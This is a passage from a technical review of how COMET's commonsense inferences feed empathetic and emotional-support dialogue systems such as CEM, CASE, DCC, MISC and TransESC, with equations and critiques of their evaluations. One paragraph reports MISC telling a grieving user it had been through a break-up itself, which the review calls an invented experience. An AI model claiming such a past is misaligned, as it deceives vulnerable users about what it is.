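Hwang and colleagues also compared COMET with GPT-3, then the largest language model of its kind, with 175 billion parameters. They showed GPT-3 five example triples for a relation, without fine-tuning it, and asked it to complete a new one. Workers accepted 73.0% of its answers, against 84.5% for the BART version of COMET, which had less than 1/400 as many parameters.

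The result showed that a small model with specialised training could outperform a far larger general one at this task. The comparison only partly measured the models' knowledge, because COMET was trained on more than a million triples and had learned the length and style of answer that ATOMIC's workers preferred, while GPT-3 had to infer these from five examples. It is also dated, because general-purpose models have improved greatly since 2020.

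### Does training teach knowledge or an interface?

Hwang and colleagues pointed out that COMET's test events were absent from its training triples, so the model must have learned about them from ordinary text. When they asked GPT2-XL to finish a sentence such as "as a result, PersonX feels", it gave acceptable answers only 36.6% of the time. After training on ATOMIC-2020, the same model reached 72.5%. They suggested that the language model may already have held much of this knowledge, and that training on the graph mainly taught it to express the knowledge as answers to the graph's questions. They left this hypothesis for others to test.

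Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, reasoned that a model should need very few examples to learn an interface to knowledge it already has. They trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on three triples for each of the 23 relations, or 69 in total. Workers accepted 75.7% of its answers, compared with 86.4% after training on the full set. Sixty-nine triples cannot contain much knowledge about thousands of unrelated events, so this is strong evidence that T5 already had most of the knowledge it needed. The same method barely helped GPT2-XL, which reached 40.1%. Smaller models may hold less of the knowledge, or may need more examples to learn how to express it.

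Da and colleagues replaced the relation symbols with English phrases, such as "After …, PersonX would want", and the models learned faster. When the researchers shuffled the phrases so that each stood for the wrong relation, a score based on word overlap with human answers fell by about half. Both results suggest that the models were using what they had learned about English.

They also measured which parameters changed during training. In the part of the model that writes the answer, most of the change was in the attention layers, which combine information from different words. The feed-forward layers, which earlier research had identified as a store of learned associations, changed little. This evidence is weaker, because a small change in the right parameters can have a large effect.

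Other results suggest that the graph gives the model new knowledge as well as a way to express what it already knows. Hwang and colleagues trained a copy of BART that had never learned from ordinary text, and workers still accepted 54.9% of its answers. Some of these were probably safe, general phrases, but the model can only have learned them from the graph. Wang, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Perform Generalizable Commonsense Inference?*, trained GPT2-XL on three graphs, including ATOMIC. For new events, the model scored much better when the correct answer was a phrase it had seen in training. Training on two of the graphs did not help it learn the third, which is surprising if training teaches a general skill of stating commonsense knowledge. However, Wang and colleagues scored answers by similarity to the reference wording, so a correct answer in different words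 may have counted as a failure.

COMET probably learns most of what it can infer about an unfamiliar event from the books and web pages on which its language model first trained, and learns the questions, the form of the answers and many of the stock phrases from ATOMIC. Reviewing ATOMIC's triples would therefore not be enough to check COMET before using it with distressed people, because some of the assumptions in its output come from that earlier text.

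## From a user's message to a reply

COMET returns a set of short phrases, which a dialogue system has to turn into a reply that fits the conversation. Sabour and colleagues built one such system, CEM, in 2021, and several later systems reuse its design. CEM converts the conversation and COMET's phrases into numbers, combines the two, and uses the result to write the reply one word at a time.

### How CEM builds a reply

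Suppose the conversation so far is the message about the dreadful phone call. CEM represents each word as a vector, here a list of 300 numbers. An encoder, a network that reads all the words together, adjusts each vector to reflect the words around it, so "call" gets different numbers in "dreadful phone call" and "call a taxi". CEM also puts a marker in front of the conversation, whose vector serves as a summary of the whole text. For a conversation *x* with *n* words, counting the marker, this step is:

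*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ = Encode(*x*)

CEM then sends the last message to COMET once for each of the relations xReact, xWant, xNeed, xIntent and xEffect, and gets five phrases each time. It joins the five phrases for each relation into one sequence and encodes that too. Sabour and colleagues treat xReact as knowledge about the user's emotion and the other four relations as knowledge about the user's situation, so xReact has its own encoder and the other four share a second one. The xReact phrases are usually single emotion words, so CEM averages their vectors. For the other relations, it keeps only the vector of a marker at the start of the sequence. Both methods produce a single vector *k*ᵣ for each relation *r*.

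The next step attaches *k*ᵣ to every word of the conversation. If [*a* ; *b*] means two vectors placed end to end, then:

*g*₁ᵣ, …, *g*ₙᵣ = Refine([*h*₁ ; *k*ᵣ], …, [*h*ₙ ; *k*ᵣ])

Refine is another encoder, which turns each 600-number input back into 300 numbers. CEM has one such encoder for xReact and one for the other four relations. Sabour and colleagues attach the knowledge to every word instead of adding it once at the end of the conversation, which lets it change how the model represents each word. For example, the vector for "call" can reflect the inference "nervous". CEM also predicts the speaker's emotion label from the marker's vector after the xReact encoder has refined it.

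Each word now has five refined vectors, one for each relation. CEM places them end to end to form *z*ⱼ, a list of 1,500 numbers for the word in position *j*, and passes it through a gate:

*m*ⱼ = MLP(σ(*z*ⱼ) ⊙ *z*ⱼ)

The function σ turns any number *v* into a value between 0 and 1, using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). ⊙ means that CEM multiplies the two lists number by number, and MLP is a small network that compresses the result to 300 numbers. For example, σ(2) is 0.88, so a 2 in the list becomes 1.76, while σ(−2) is 0.12, so a −2 becomes −0.24. Sabour and colleagues describe the σ values as the importance of each relation for the reply. This overstates what the values do, because each one depends only on the number it multiplies, so any comparison between relations happens in the MLP.

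Finally, a decoder writes the reply *y*. It chooses each word *y*ₜ using the words it has already written and the mixed vectors:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = ∏ₜ *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ)

∏ₜ multiplies the probabilities of all the words in the reply. COMET's phrases reach the decoder only as part of these vectors, so the decoder cannot look up or discard an individual phrase. If "nervous" is right and "happy" is wrong, the average already includes both.

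CEM learns all these steps together. Training raises the probability of the human listener's reply and of the correct emotion label, but there are no labels for which inferences were right. A third part of the loss is meant to reduce stock replies such as "I am sorry to hear that", which models trained on EmpatheticDialogues tend to overuse, by giving common words less weight than rare ones. This part counts 1.5 times as much as either of the other two. It could make CEM's replies more specific even if COMET's phrases contributed nothing, which complicates any comparison with earlier systems.

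Sabour and colleagues give three examples. In one, a speaker felt ready for a puppy and "put the word out". COMET's inferences included "excited" and "to get a dog", and CEM replied, "That is great! Did you get a good dog?" The human listener asked what the phrase meant. In another, a speaker was nearly run off the road by a drunk driver and mentioned having felt guilty. COMET inferred guilt and also that nobody was harmed, and CEM replied that it was glad the speaker did not get hurt. The human listener asked why the speaker had felt guilty, which the inferences do not explain. Sabour and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, and the reply about a dog could have come from the word "puppy" without COMET's inferences.

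### Why CEM omits xAttr

Sabour and colleagues leave out xAttr, the relation for how others see PersonX, because predicting someone's character from one event means judging that person, which they say is not part of empathy. Their concern is reasonable, since a system that inferred "irresponsible" from a message about late rent might reflect that judgment in its reply.

Omitting xAttr also makes practical sense, because it did not help much when Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2020) tried adding it in *COSMIC*, which used COMET to recognise emotions in conversations. COMET's answers for xAttr were mostly single words, such as "stubborn", "patient" or "calm", and changed abruptly from one message to the next for the same person, whereas a character trait should be more stable. Omitting xAttr does not remove every judgment, because COMET can produce a similar one under another relation, for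 example by giving "to avoid responsibility" as someone's intent.

### Choosing what to send to COMET

CEM queries COMET with the last message because that is the one the system has to answer. But people often explain early in a conversation what happened and then comment on it. A speaker who has described a break-up may not mention it in the last message, and COMET then has only that message to infer from.

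Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Cause-Aware Empathetic Response Generation via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning*, send COMET the words that state the cause of the emotion instead. In their break-up example, COMET's inferences from the last message included "to make a decision" and "to go sleep". From "I just broke up with my girlfriend", it inferred "to move on", which is far more useful to a listener.

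EmpatheticDialogues does not mark causes, so Chen and colleagues used a dataset that does to train a language model to find them. On 100 EmpatheticDialogues conversations that they checked by hand, the model scored 72% on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly chosen words. Some queries will therefore contain the wrong part of the conversation, but three evaluators still rated the resulting knowledge well above knowledge from the last message. On a scale from 1 to 5, coherence with the conversation rose from 3.24 to 4.47, and empathy from 3.61 to 4.12.

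The ratings partly depend on how the evaluators read the relations. One speaker had burned their hair with a hair dryer. From the last message, COMET generated the inference that the person needed "to have a hair dryer", which Chen and colleagues count as a conflict with the conversation. But xNeed stands for what someone needed beforehand, and burning your hair with a hair dryer requires having one. From the cause span, COMET generated "to have a haircut", which makes little sense as a precondition but sounds sensible as advice. Their system then puts this inference into a prompt as "He needs to have a haircut", which turns a past requirement into a present need. The higher score may therefore partly reflect phrases that suit the prompt better, whether or not they fit the ATOMIC relations better.

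A cause span can also be out of date. Another speaker's husband had dismantled the bathroom and left it unfinished for six months. In the last message, the speaker reported calling a contractor that day. COMET inferred "gets yelled at by wife" from this message, which fits the husband better than the speaker. The cause span, about the unfinished bathroom, gave more relevant phrases, such as "to finish repairs promptly". But the human listener replied "Good call!" to the news about the contractor, which the cause span leaves out. A system could query COMET with both pieces of text, but it would then have more phrases to sort through.

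A third option is the speaker's written description of the situation, which EmpatheticDialogues includes but real users do not usually provide. It is usually a short summary of the event, similar to the text COMET was trained on.

### "They never pay for anything"

*Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* describes DCC, a 2026 system built on CEM's code, and prints COMET's full output for one conversation. The speaker thinks their friends are only around for the money, and the listener asks why. The speaker replies, "They never pay for anything and always look to me when the bill comes." The situation description says that the speaker is sick of being used and is done with these friends. DCC runs the BART version of COMET on both the reply and the situation description. The table shows most of the phrases COMET generated.

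| Relation | From the conversation | From the situation description |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | to avoid paying; to avoid responsibility; to not be bothered | to be alone (twice); to be free; to not be used |
| xNeed | to go to a restaurant; to go to the shop; to not pay for anything | to have had enough; to be angry with them |
| xWant | to pay the bill (twice); to get out of debt; to get their money back | to be alone (twice); to move on; to leave |
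| xEffect | they get a receipt; they have to pay for it; they do not want to pay | get a restraining order; get a new friend; get angry |
| xReact | annoyed, angry, happy, sad, satisfied | angry, sad, upset, frustrated, annoyed |

The intents in the middle column describe the friends instead of the user. "They" is the subject of the message, so COMET treats the friends as PersonX and gives their motives for not paying. These motives are plausible and even support the user's complaint. But CEM is designed on the assumption that xIntent describes the user, and the vector doesn't mark "to avoid responsibility" as someone else's intent. A reply based on it could attribute the friends' behaviour to the user.

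The reactions seem to mix two points of view. "Annoyed", "angry" and "sad" fit the speaker, while "happy" and "satisfied" fit friends who have just had a free meal. COMET does not label whose feelings these are, so this reading is a guess. Either way, CEM would combine all five words into one vector. The wants are also mixed. The speaker may want the money back, but "to get out of debt" has no basis in the conversation.

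When the friends are PersonX, the user's feelings belong under oReact, but CEM and DCC never query COMET for that relation. A system could add oReact when the user is not the subject of the message, or rewrite the event as "PersonX always has to pay for PersonX's friends". Either way, the system must work out who did what before it queries COMET.

A cause-based query would probably not help, because the speaker's last message already explains why they felt used. The situation description does much better. Its subject is "I", and all five reactions fit the label "annoyed". But "to be alone" appears four times, and "get a restraining order" is far too drastic for a dispute about restaurant bills.

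The human listener suggested that next time the speaker announce what each person owes and put only their own share on the table. Neither set of inferences contains a way to deal with the bill. They describe the speaker's anger and wish to leave.

### COSMIC and COMET's hidden vectors

Once COMET has produced "satisfied", a later component has to handle it. Ghosal and colleagues avoid this step in COSMIC by removing the part of COMET that writes phrases. They give COMET a message and a relation, and take the 768 numbers it has computed just before it would start writing. They do this for xIntent, xEffect, xReact, oEffect and oReact, treating the person who wrote the message as PersonX and the other participants as the others.

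COSMIC predicts the emotion of each message and does not write replies. It keeps several running summaries of each participant, which it updates after every message. For example, the summary that Ghosal and colleagues call a speaker's internal state changes as follows:

*q*ₜ = GRU(*q*ₜ₋₁, [*a*ₜ ; *v*ₜ])

Here *q*ₜ is the summary after message *t*, *a*ₜ is a vector for the earlier conversation, *v*ₜ is COMET's vector for xEffect, and GRU is a network that combines an old summary with new information. For the listener, COSMIC uses oEffect instead. It also keeps a separate summary of each person's intent, which changes only when that person speaks. In one argument, COMET gave "annoyed" as the reaction for the first message, and Ghosal and colleagues suggest that this helped COSMIC predict frustration in the same speaker's next message.

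A vector can carry information about several possible feelings without limiting the system to five phrases, and it avoids the near-duplicates that beam search produces. However, people cannot read a vector, so the researchers had to generate phrases separately to explain their example. Nor could a developer find and delete "satisfied" from a list of 768 numbers. This is a serious drawback in a system for distressed people, where someone may need to find out why a reply went wrong.

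Hidden vectors also do not identify who fills which role. COSMIC treats the speaker as PersonX and the people in the chat as the "others". In the message about the restaurant bills, however, PersonX is a group of absent friends, and the speaker is the person affected. COSMIC would therefore assign oReact, the relation that best captures the speaker's feelings, to the listener.

### Relevance filters

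Systems that keep COMET's phrases can remove the irrelevant ones before encoding them. To train such a filter, researchers need examples of relevant and irrelevant inferences. *ComFact* provides about 293,000 human judgments on triples from ATOMIC-2020, each paired with a passage from a dialogue or story. Two workers first judged a triple against one message. If its relevance was uncertain, they judged it again with the previous two messages and then with the next two.

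This procedure separates triples that are relevant to the message itself from those that become relevant because of earlier or later parts of the conversation. In one conversation, a speaker who likes working out at the gym later says that they drink at bars and so have to stay healthy. The earlier remark about the gym makes it relevant to infer that staying healthy requires exercise, while the inference that someone who likes to drink is thirsty is irrelevant even though it matches the word "drink". Only about a quarter of the triples whose words matched a passage were fully relevant to it.

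The best filter performed far better than word matching but much worse than people. Its F1 score, which combines the share of relevant triples it keeps with the share of kept triples that are relevant, ranged from 0.65 to 0.77 across the four sources of text, while people scored 0.90 to 0.95. The researchers left out the 12% to 24% of triples that one worker found at least somewhat relevant and the other found irrelevant, so these scores cover the easier cases.

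Filters also tend to lose the inferences that depend most on context. In one test, a filter given the conversation so far found 74% of the triples relevant to the message alone but 63% of those that needed the earlier messages. This is a problem for empathetic dialogue, where a reply often seems attentive because it recalls something the user said earlier. Filtering COMET's phrases before giving them to CEM still brought CEM's replies somewhat closer to the human ones on most measures of wording.

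Hao and Kong (2025) applied the same idea to ESConv in *Enhancing Emotional Support Conversations*. They trained a filter on about 6,500 ComFact judgments covering xIntent, xWant, xNeed and xEffect. In their example, a seeker feels lonely, wants to leave their marriage, and says they dislike going out with their husband because he drinks too much. COMET generates four intents: "to be independent", "to be safe", "to be alone" and "have fun". The filter removes only "have fun".

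The filter removes phrases unrelated to the conversation, but a closely related phrase can still be false. "To be alone", for example, is relevant to leaving a marriage but is a doubtful description of someone who has just said they are lonely. Hao and Kong acknowledge that their filter may also discard useful knowledge. The filter was trained on everyday chats, stories and film summaries, not on conversations between a seeker and a supporter.

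Cai, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Empathetic Dialogue Generation by Dynamically Infusing Commonsense Knowledge*, select knowledge by emotion instead. Their system predicts the speaker's emotion from the conversation and from each relation's phrases, and repeatedly removes the relation that conflicts most with the conversation. The decoder then uses a gate to balance what remains against the conversation:

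output = α × knowledge + (1 − α) × conversation

The system calculates α, a number between 0 and 1, from both vectors. When α is near zero, COMET has almost no effect on the decoder, which is useful when all the phrases are poor.

This method works best when the system recognises the emotion correctly. If it mistakes anger for satisfaction, it will tend to keep knowledge that supports the mistake. An inference can also match the emotion but be unrelated to the event. In the ratings by Chen and colleagues, knowledge selected by this method scored about as high for empathy as knowledge from cause-based queries (4.15 against 4.12), but lower for coherence (3.98 against 4.47). The method also removes whole relations, so it cannot delete "satisfied" while keeping "angry".

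### How CASE links situations to feelings

CEM processes the user's feelings and situation separately until they reach its gate. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2022) object in *CASE* that each changes the meaning of the other. Someone who intends to go to the beach may be excited about the trip or disappointed that it has fallen through, and the same intent calls for a different reply in each case.

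CASE splits the last message into parts and queries COMET with each part as well as with the whole. This should help when a message describes several events, because COMET tends to mix them up. CASE then builds a graph linking each part to COMET's inferences about it and to the neighbouring parts. A second graph connects words in the conversation with emotional words from ConceptNet, such as "frighten" and "terrify" in a story about tornadoes.

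Unlike CEM, CASE keeps a separate vector for every inference about the situation and weighs these vectors by attention. Attention gives each inference *i* a score *s*ᵢ for how well it matches the conversation, then turns the scores into weights:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

For three inferences with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. During training, CASE also calculates a set of weights from the human listener's reply, and learns to produce similar weights from the conversation alone. This is sensible because the human reply gives a clue about which inferences mattered. However, the weights always add up to 1, so attention distributes the full weight among the inferences even if all of them are wrong.

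CASE links situations and feelings with a second score, *f*(*a*, *b*) = σ(*a*ᵀ*Wb*), where *a* is the vector of an inference about the situation, *b* is the vector of a feeling, and *W* is a table of numbers that the model learns. Training raises the score for pairs that belong together and lowers it for pairs that don't. CASE does this once for the conversation as a whole and once for each inference, which it pairs with COMET's reactions to the same part of the message. After training, "to give up" should score high with "frustrated", and "to try harder" with "hopeful".

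CASE treats inferences as belonging together when COMET generated them from the same text. If COMET generates inferences from the friends' point of view, CASE learns to associate "to avoid paying" with a mixture of annoyance and satisfaction. This training makes the inferences more consistent with one another, but it does not check whether they describe the user.

One example reply from CASE also shows the limits of combining fragments. A speaker recalled being terrified of tornadoes as a child and said that something their mother told them on the phone had calmed them. CASE used "to be safe" and "good" and replied that it was glad the speaker was able "to stay safe and get a little better". The human listener said that the mother sounded awesome. CASE's reply included a suitable feeling and a related goal but left out the mother's help, which was the point of the story.

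### Filtering and word-by-word retrieval in DCC

DCC is designed to vary how much the system uses each relation, both between conversations and within a single reply. For each relation, it makes one vector from the conversation's phrases, one from the situation description's phrases, and a third that blends the two by attention. A weighted sum of the three replaces *k*ᵣ in CEM's design. In the example about the friends, this could let the consistent reactions from the description outweigh the mixed ones from the conversation.

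DCC also keeps the original relation vectors, five from each source, for the decoder to use later. A filter first gives each of them a weight. It compares the relation's vector with a summary of the conversation to obtain a score *s*ᵣ, and then calculates:

αᵣ = 5 × exp(*s*ᵣ) / Σ exp(*s*)

The sum covers the five relations from the same source. If all five scores are equal, every weight is 1, so a weight above 1 strengthens a relation and a weight below 1 weakens it. Before writing each word, the decoder uses attention to draw on the ten weighted vectors. CEM adds the knowledge once, before the reply begins, whereas DCC can draw on a feeling for one word and an event for the next. The additions increase the average time per reply from 84 to 111 milliseconds on the same graphics card, a difference a user would hardly notice.

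Over the 5,255 test cases, the filter almost removed xReact, giving it an average weight of 0.112 for phrases from the conversation and 0.053 for those from the situation description. The other four relations averaged between 1.21 and 1.25, close to the 1.25 that each would get if the filter deleted xReact and treated the rest equally. Weights cannot be negative, so an average of 0.112 means that xReact reached the neutral value of 1 in at most about 11% of cases. The filter therefore seems to have learned to suppress xReact in general and to adjust the other relations somewhat from case to case. For a parent anxious about a son starting college, for example, it gave the conversation's xIntent a weight of 1.40.

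Emotion may still be useful for writing replies, because the filter affects only the extra vectors that the decoder uses for each word. The decoder also receives information about emotion through the conversation itself, which DCC, like CEM, has already refined with xReact. DCC also predicts emotion from this refined conversation. The filter may be removing information that the decoder already has, or it may be removing xReact because it too often contains contradictions such as "angry" and "satisfied". *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* cautions against concluding that emotion is useless for writing replies, and does not determine why the filter behaves this way.

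The decoder's attention seems at first to contradict the filter. One speaker described a police car that drove at them head-on while its driver was looking away, and DCC replied, "That is terrible! Did you call the cops?" When the decoder generated "terrible", xReact received 99% of its attention to the conversation's vectors and 82% of its attention to the description's vectors. When it generated "cops", xReact's share for the description fell to 15%, and most of the attention went to relations with phrases such as "a police officer".

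These percentages exaggerate xReact's contribution, because the filter has already shrunk the xReact vectors that the decoder attends to. With the average weights, the 82% of attention on the description's xReact contributes about 0.82 × 0.053 = 0.04, while the 18% on the four other relations contributes about 0.18 × 1.24 = 0.22, roughly five times as much. This calculation is approximate, since the weights in this conversation may differ from the average and the network transforms the vectors further, but attention alone does not show how much a relation influenced a word.

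The reply about the police car is also odd, because it suggests calling the police about a danger the police had caused. The retrieved phrases may have helped the decoder find the topic, but they did not show who had done what. In another case, a speaker said that scary movies had left them too afraid to sleep alone for years. DCC's attention moved from fear to inferences about going to the movies, and it replied, "What movie did you see?"

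## Systems for emotional support and counselling

Unlike a listener in EmpatheticDialogues, a supporter in ESConv also has to explore the problem, choose a strategy for each message, and notice whether the seeker is feeling better. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-enhanced Mixed-initiative Dialogue System for Emotional Support Conversations*, measured part of this difference. They counted a message as taking the initiative if it asked about the problem or offered information or a suggestion. About 28% of listeners' messages in EmpatheticDialogues did so, compared with 48% of supporters' messages in ESConv.

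Timing also matters. Early in ESConv conversations, messages that took the initiative reduced the seeker's emotional intensity less than comforting messages did, probably because people find it upsetting to describe a problem. Near the end, they reduced it more. These results are approximate because seekers rated their feelings only before and after the chat, and Deng and colleagues used a model to estimate the intensity in between.

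COMET's inferences, such as "sad" or "to be alone", may describe a seeker correctly, but they don't determine whether a system should ask a question, offer comfort or make a suggestion. Each inference also covers only a single message, so the system needs another way to track how the seeker's state changes during the conversation.

### MISC and mixed strategies

*MISC* describes a system that uses COMET and chooses a support strategy. The system queries COMET with the seeker's last message and the problem description the seeker wrote before the chat. It keeps up to 30 inferences from the message and 20 from the description, including some for the xAttr relation, which CEM omits. An attention mechanism then gives more weight to the inferences that fit the conversation.

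Liu and colleagues' model chooses one strategy and writes a reply to suit it. MISC gives each of the eight strategies a probability and blends them:

*h* = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*t*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is the probability of strategy *j*, and *t*ⱼ is the model's learned vector for that strategy. For example, *h* might be 60% self-disclosure, 30% reflecting feelings and 10% reassurance. Blending strategies makes sense because one message can do several things, such as reflecting a feeling and then asking about it. The decoder uses the conversation, both sets of inferences and the blended strategy to write each word.

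MISC's strategy matched the human supporter's in 31.6% of cases, compared with 28.6% for Liu and colleagues' model. Both systems were built on the small, 90-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, a dialogue model. Several strategies may suit the same moment, so a choice that differs from the supporter's is not necessarily a mistake. Three raters with backgrounds in linguistics and psychology scored the replies from 0 to 2 without knowing which model had produced them. MISC averaged 1.44 for empathy and 1.06 for knowledge, compared with 1.21 and 0.74 for the earlier model.

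*MISC* also reports the effects of removing or replacing parts of the system. BLEU-2 and METEOR measure how closely a reply's wording matches the human supporter's, and METEOR also counts related word forms and synonyms as matches.

| Version | BLEU-2 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7.31 | 11.05 |
| No strategy | 7.09 | 9.85 |
| One strategy instead of a blend | 6.30 | 10.22 |
| No inferences from the description | 6.35 | 10.06 |
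| No inferences from the last message | 6.49 | 10.09 |
| Emotion label instead of COMET | 7.09 | 10.53 |

Every change lowered both scores. Oddly, replacing all of COMET's inferences with an emotion label lowered them less than removing either set of inferences alone. The label may be a good substitute for much of what COMET provides, or the scores may vary considerably between training runs, but it is hard to tell with only one score for each version. Either way, COMET's advantage over the label was small, at 0.22 points of BLEU-2 and 0.52 of METEOR.

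In one example, a seeker whose boyfriend had ended a long-distance relationship asked whether the supporter had ever gone through a break-up. COMET's inferences included "hurt" and "sad", and MISC replied that it had, and that the break-up was "very painful". The paper labels this reply "Strong Empathy". The reply names a fitting emotion but invents the experience. Self-disclosure is one of the eight ESConv strategies, and human supporters used it honestly, so a model that learns to imitate them will also learn to claim a past it doesn't have. The human supporter in this conversation avoided the question and said that the seeker seemed stressed and wanted to know how to move forward.

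### TransESC and turn-by-turn tracking

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (*TransESC*, 2023) objected that MISC should not be given the seeker's description of the problem, because a supporter learns about the problem only as the conversation goes on. Their system follows the conversation from message to message.

TransESC keeps a set of vectors, called states, for each recent message. One state represents what the message is about. Another represents the strategy if the supporter wrote the message, or the emotion if the seeker did. The system updates each state in two steps. It first looks at earlier states of the same type, so that a strategy can depend on the strategies before it. It then looks at states of other types, so that the strategy can also depend on the seeker's emotion. A gate combines the results:

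*ŝ* = *g* ⊙ *s*′ + (1 − *g*) ⊙ *s*″

Here *s*′ is the result of the first step, *s*″ is the result of the second, and *g* is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the system calculates from both. During training, TransESC also predicts each message's keywords and its strategy or emotion from these states.

TransESC uses COMET to help represent the emotion states. Like COSMIC, it uses COMET's hidden vectors instead of its phrases, taking xReact for the seeker's messages and oReact for the supporter's. This use of oReact is sensible because the supporter is PersonX in their own messages and the seeker is the other person, so the vector can carry information about how the seeker may have taken the last reply. For messages such as "They never pay for anything", however, xReact may still describe somebody other than the seeker.

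On ESConv, TransESC matched the human supporter's strategy in 34.7% of cases, compared with 31.7% for MISC. Its BLEU-2 score was 7.64, compared with 6.57 for MISC. Zhao and colleagues also had three annotators play the seeker in 100 scenarios and chat with the systems. The annotators preferred TransESC to MISC in 64.0% of comparisons, preferred MISC in 17.7%, and called the rest ties. They preferred TransESC to Liu and colleagues' model in 51.7% of comparisons and preferred Liu and colleagues' model in 26.0%.

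None of the systems received the seeker's description in these chats. MISC had beaten Liu and colleagues' model in tests by MISC's developers, but here it did worse against TransESC than that model did. Some of MISC's earlier advantage may therefore have come from the description. The annotators were also acting, so their preferences do not show which system would have helped someone in distress.

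Removing the strategy states from TransESC lowered BLEU-2 from 7.64 to 6.68, while removing the states for message content lowered it to 7.04 and removing the emotion states lowered it to 7.14. Without the emotion states, ROUGE-L, which rewards long sequences of words shared with the human reply, barely changed (17.51 to 17.45). Removing the emotion states also removed COMET's vectors, so COMET probably contributed little to TransESC's scores.

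Zhao and colleagues suggest that noise in the emotion labels and in COMET's output explains the small effect. ESConv has no emotion labels for individual messages, so they used a program to assign each message one of six labels. Kearns (2023), in *Enhancing Empathy in Text-Based Teletherapy with Emotional State Inference*, objects to any labels from third parties because a model trained on them learns what people would expect someone to feel, which may not be what that person felt. Automatic labels have the same weakness and add the program's own errors.

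In one of TransESC's published examples, the seeker said they felt like a failure in life, then added, "But I am trying, thanks." TransESC detected joy, which led it to move on to suggestions, and it advised the seeker to focus on what was important to them. The human supporter made a much more useful suggestion, which was to look for nearby temp agencies that might have job leads. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that current systems tend to give safe, general replies.

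The system also tracks change over only a short stretch of conversation. It worked best when the states went back two supporter messages, and BLEU-2 fell when the researchers extended this to three, four or five. ESConv conversations are far longer, so the states would not normally connect the seeker's mood at the end with their mood at the start.

### Reflections in counselling

In *Knowledge Enhanced Reflection Generation for Counseling Dialogues*, Shen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2022) trained models to write a counsellor's reflections, using transcripts of 277 motivational interviewing sessions on subjects such as smoking and weight. If a client says it was hard to stick to a diet this week, the counsellor might say, "You're wondering whether you'll be able to lose weight this way." The client never mentioned losing weight, so the counsellor has to infer that goal.

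In one version, the researchers used COMET to generate inferences about phrases from the client's messages. For "lose weight", for example, COMET inferred that a person first has to "eat less". The researchers placed each inference next to its phrase and hid it from the rest of the text so that it could not change the meaning of unrelated words. They used a COMET model trained on ConceptNet, so its relations were not those of ATOMIC.

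Adding COMET's inferences raised ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap of single words with the counsellor's reply, from 18.94 to 20.45. Two annotators rated 50 replies from each model and scored the model with COMET higher for fluency, coherence and reflectiveness. But they found only 22% of the inferences helpful, and they did not choose that model's replies as the best more often than those of the model without added knowledge. The improvement may therefore have come partly from something other than the meaning of the inferences. Shen and colleagues say that the difference between how models use such knowledge and how people judge it needs closer study.

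They concluded that causal and intentional relations help more than other kinds. They tested this by retrieving facts directly from ConceptNet, without COMET, and removing one category of relation at a time. The table shows some of the results.

| Category removed | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.63 | 29.19 | 14.28 |
| Intentional | 15.50 | 26.69 | 13.00 |
| Causal | 15.02 | 28.60 | 13.91 |
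| Encyclopaedic (from DBpedia) | 15.46 | 27.89 | 13.60 |
| Comparison | 15.66 | 28.34 | 13.96 |
| Temporal | 15.80 | 29.14 | 14.56 |

The evidence for intentional relations is fairly good, since removing them caused the largest drop in both ROUGE-1 and METEOR. This result also fits motivational interviewing, where the counsellor tries to bring out a client's reasons for changing. The evidence for causal relations is weaker. Removing them caused the largest drop in BLEU-1, but it lowered ROUGE-1 and METEOR less than removing encyclopaedic facts did, and those facts are unlikely to be central to counselling.

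The researchers also chose the facts using the counsellor's actual reply, which a real system would not have because it would still need to write one. The results therefore show which kinds of fact resemble what counsellors go on to say, but a system might not find those facts by itself. The results lend some support to using xIntent in counselling, but only by analogy, because the researchers did not test ATOMIC's relations.

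### How much psychological content general graphs contain

General graphs contain little about many subjects that come up in counselling. Shen and colleagues found that ConceptNet had three kinds of relation for Chantix, a drug that helps people stop smoking, compared with eleven for "daughter", and nothing on the drug's side effects or recommended use. They filled some of the gaps by searching the web for 452 medical terms and using a classifier to pick out 22,980 sentences about causes and effects. They checked the list of terms by hand but do not report that clinicians checked the sentences.

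Even so, ConceptNet, the general graph, was more useful. When the researchers used the real reply to help choose facts, the web sentences raised ROUGE-1 from 18.94 to 24.23, while ConceptNet raised it to 29.19. ConceptNet is much larger and covers more of what clients talk about, which is often family, food or work.

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the objection more broadly in *Improving Mental Health Support Response Generation with Event-based Knowledge Graph*. They describe the psychological parts of ConceptNet, ATOMIC and a third graph, ASER, as "extremely sparse". They give counts only for ASER, a graph of events and states whose core version has 53 million nodes and 52 million links. They selected events that contained at least two words from a list of 1,304 mental health terms and resembled sentences from Reddit's mental health forums. This left 178,000 nodes with only 8,000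 links between them, about one for every 22 nodes.

This sparseness is partly due to the counting method, which keeps a link only if the events at both ends are selected, and the selected events are about 0.3% of the graph. A random selection of the same size would be expected to keep about 590 links, so mental health events in ASER are linked to one another more often than chance would predict. Even so, the count shows that a program could seldom move directly from one such event to another. It does not measure how many links these events have to the rest of the graph.

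The count is also weak evidence about ATOMIC, which has many triples about feelings and wishes. ATOMIC is probably weak on other things a supporter or counsellor would need to know, such as how people cope with a problem, what treatment involves, or how an illness changes someone's reactions. Its short, frequent events make such content unlikely, but Tong and colleagues did not measure this.

### MHKG, HEAL and COKE

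Researchers have built knowledge graphs for emotional support in several ways. Tong and colleagues made MHKG by keeping the 178,000 events from ASER and adding new links drawn from Reddit. *HEAL* (Welivita and Pu, 2022) built a graph from about a million accounts of distress on Reddit and the replies to them. *COKE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) started from ATOMIC's events and used a large language model to write what a person might think, feel and do in each situation.

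| Graph | Source of the content | Human checking |
|---|---|---|
| MHKG | Events from ASER, links from Reddit replies | No check by clinicians described |
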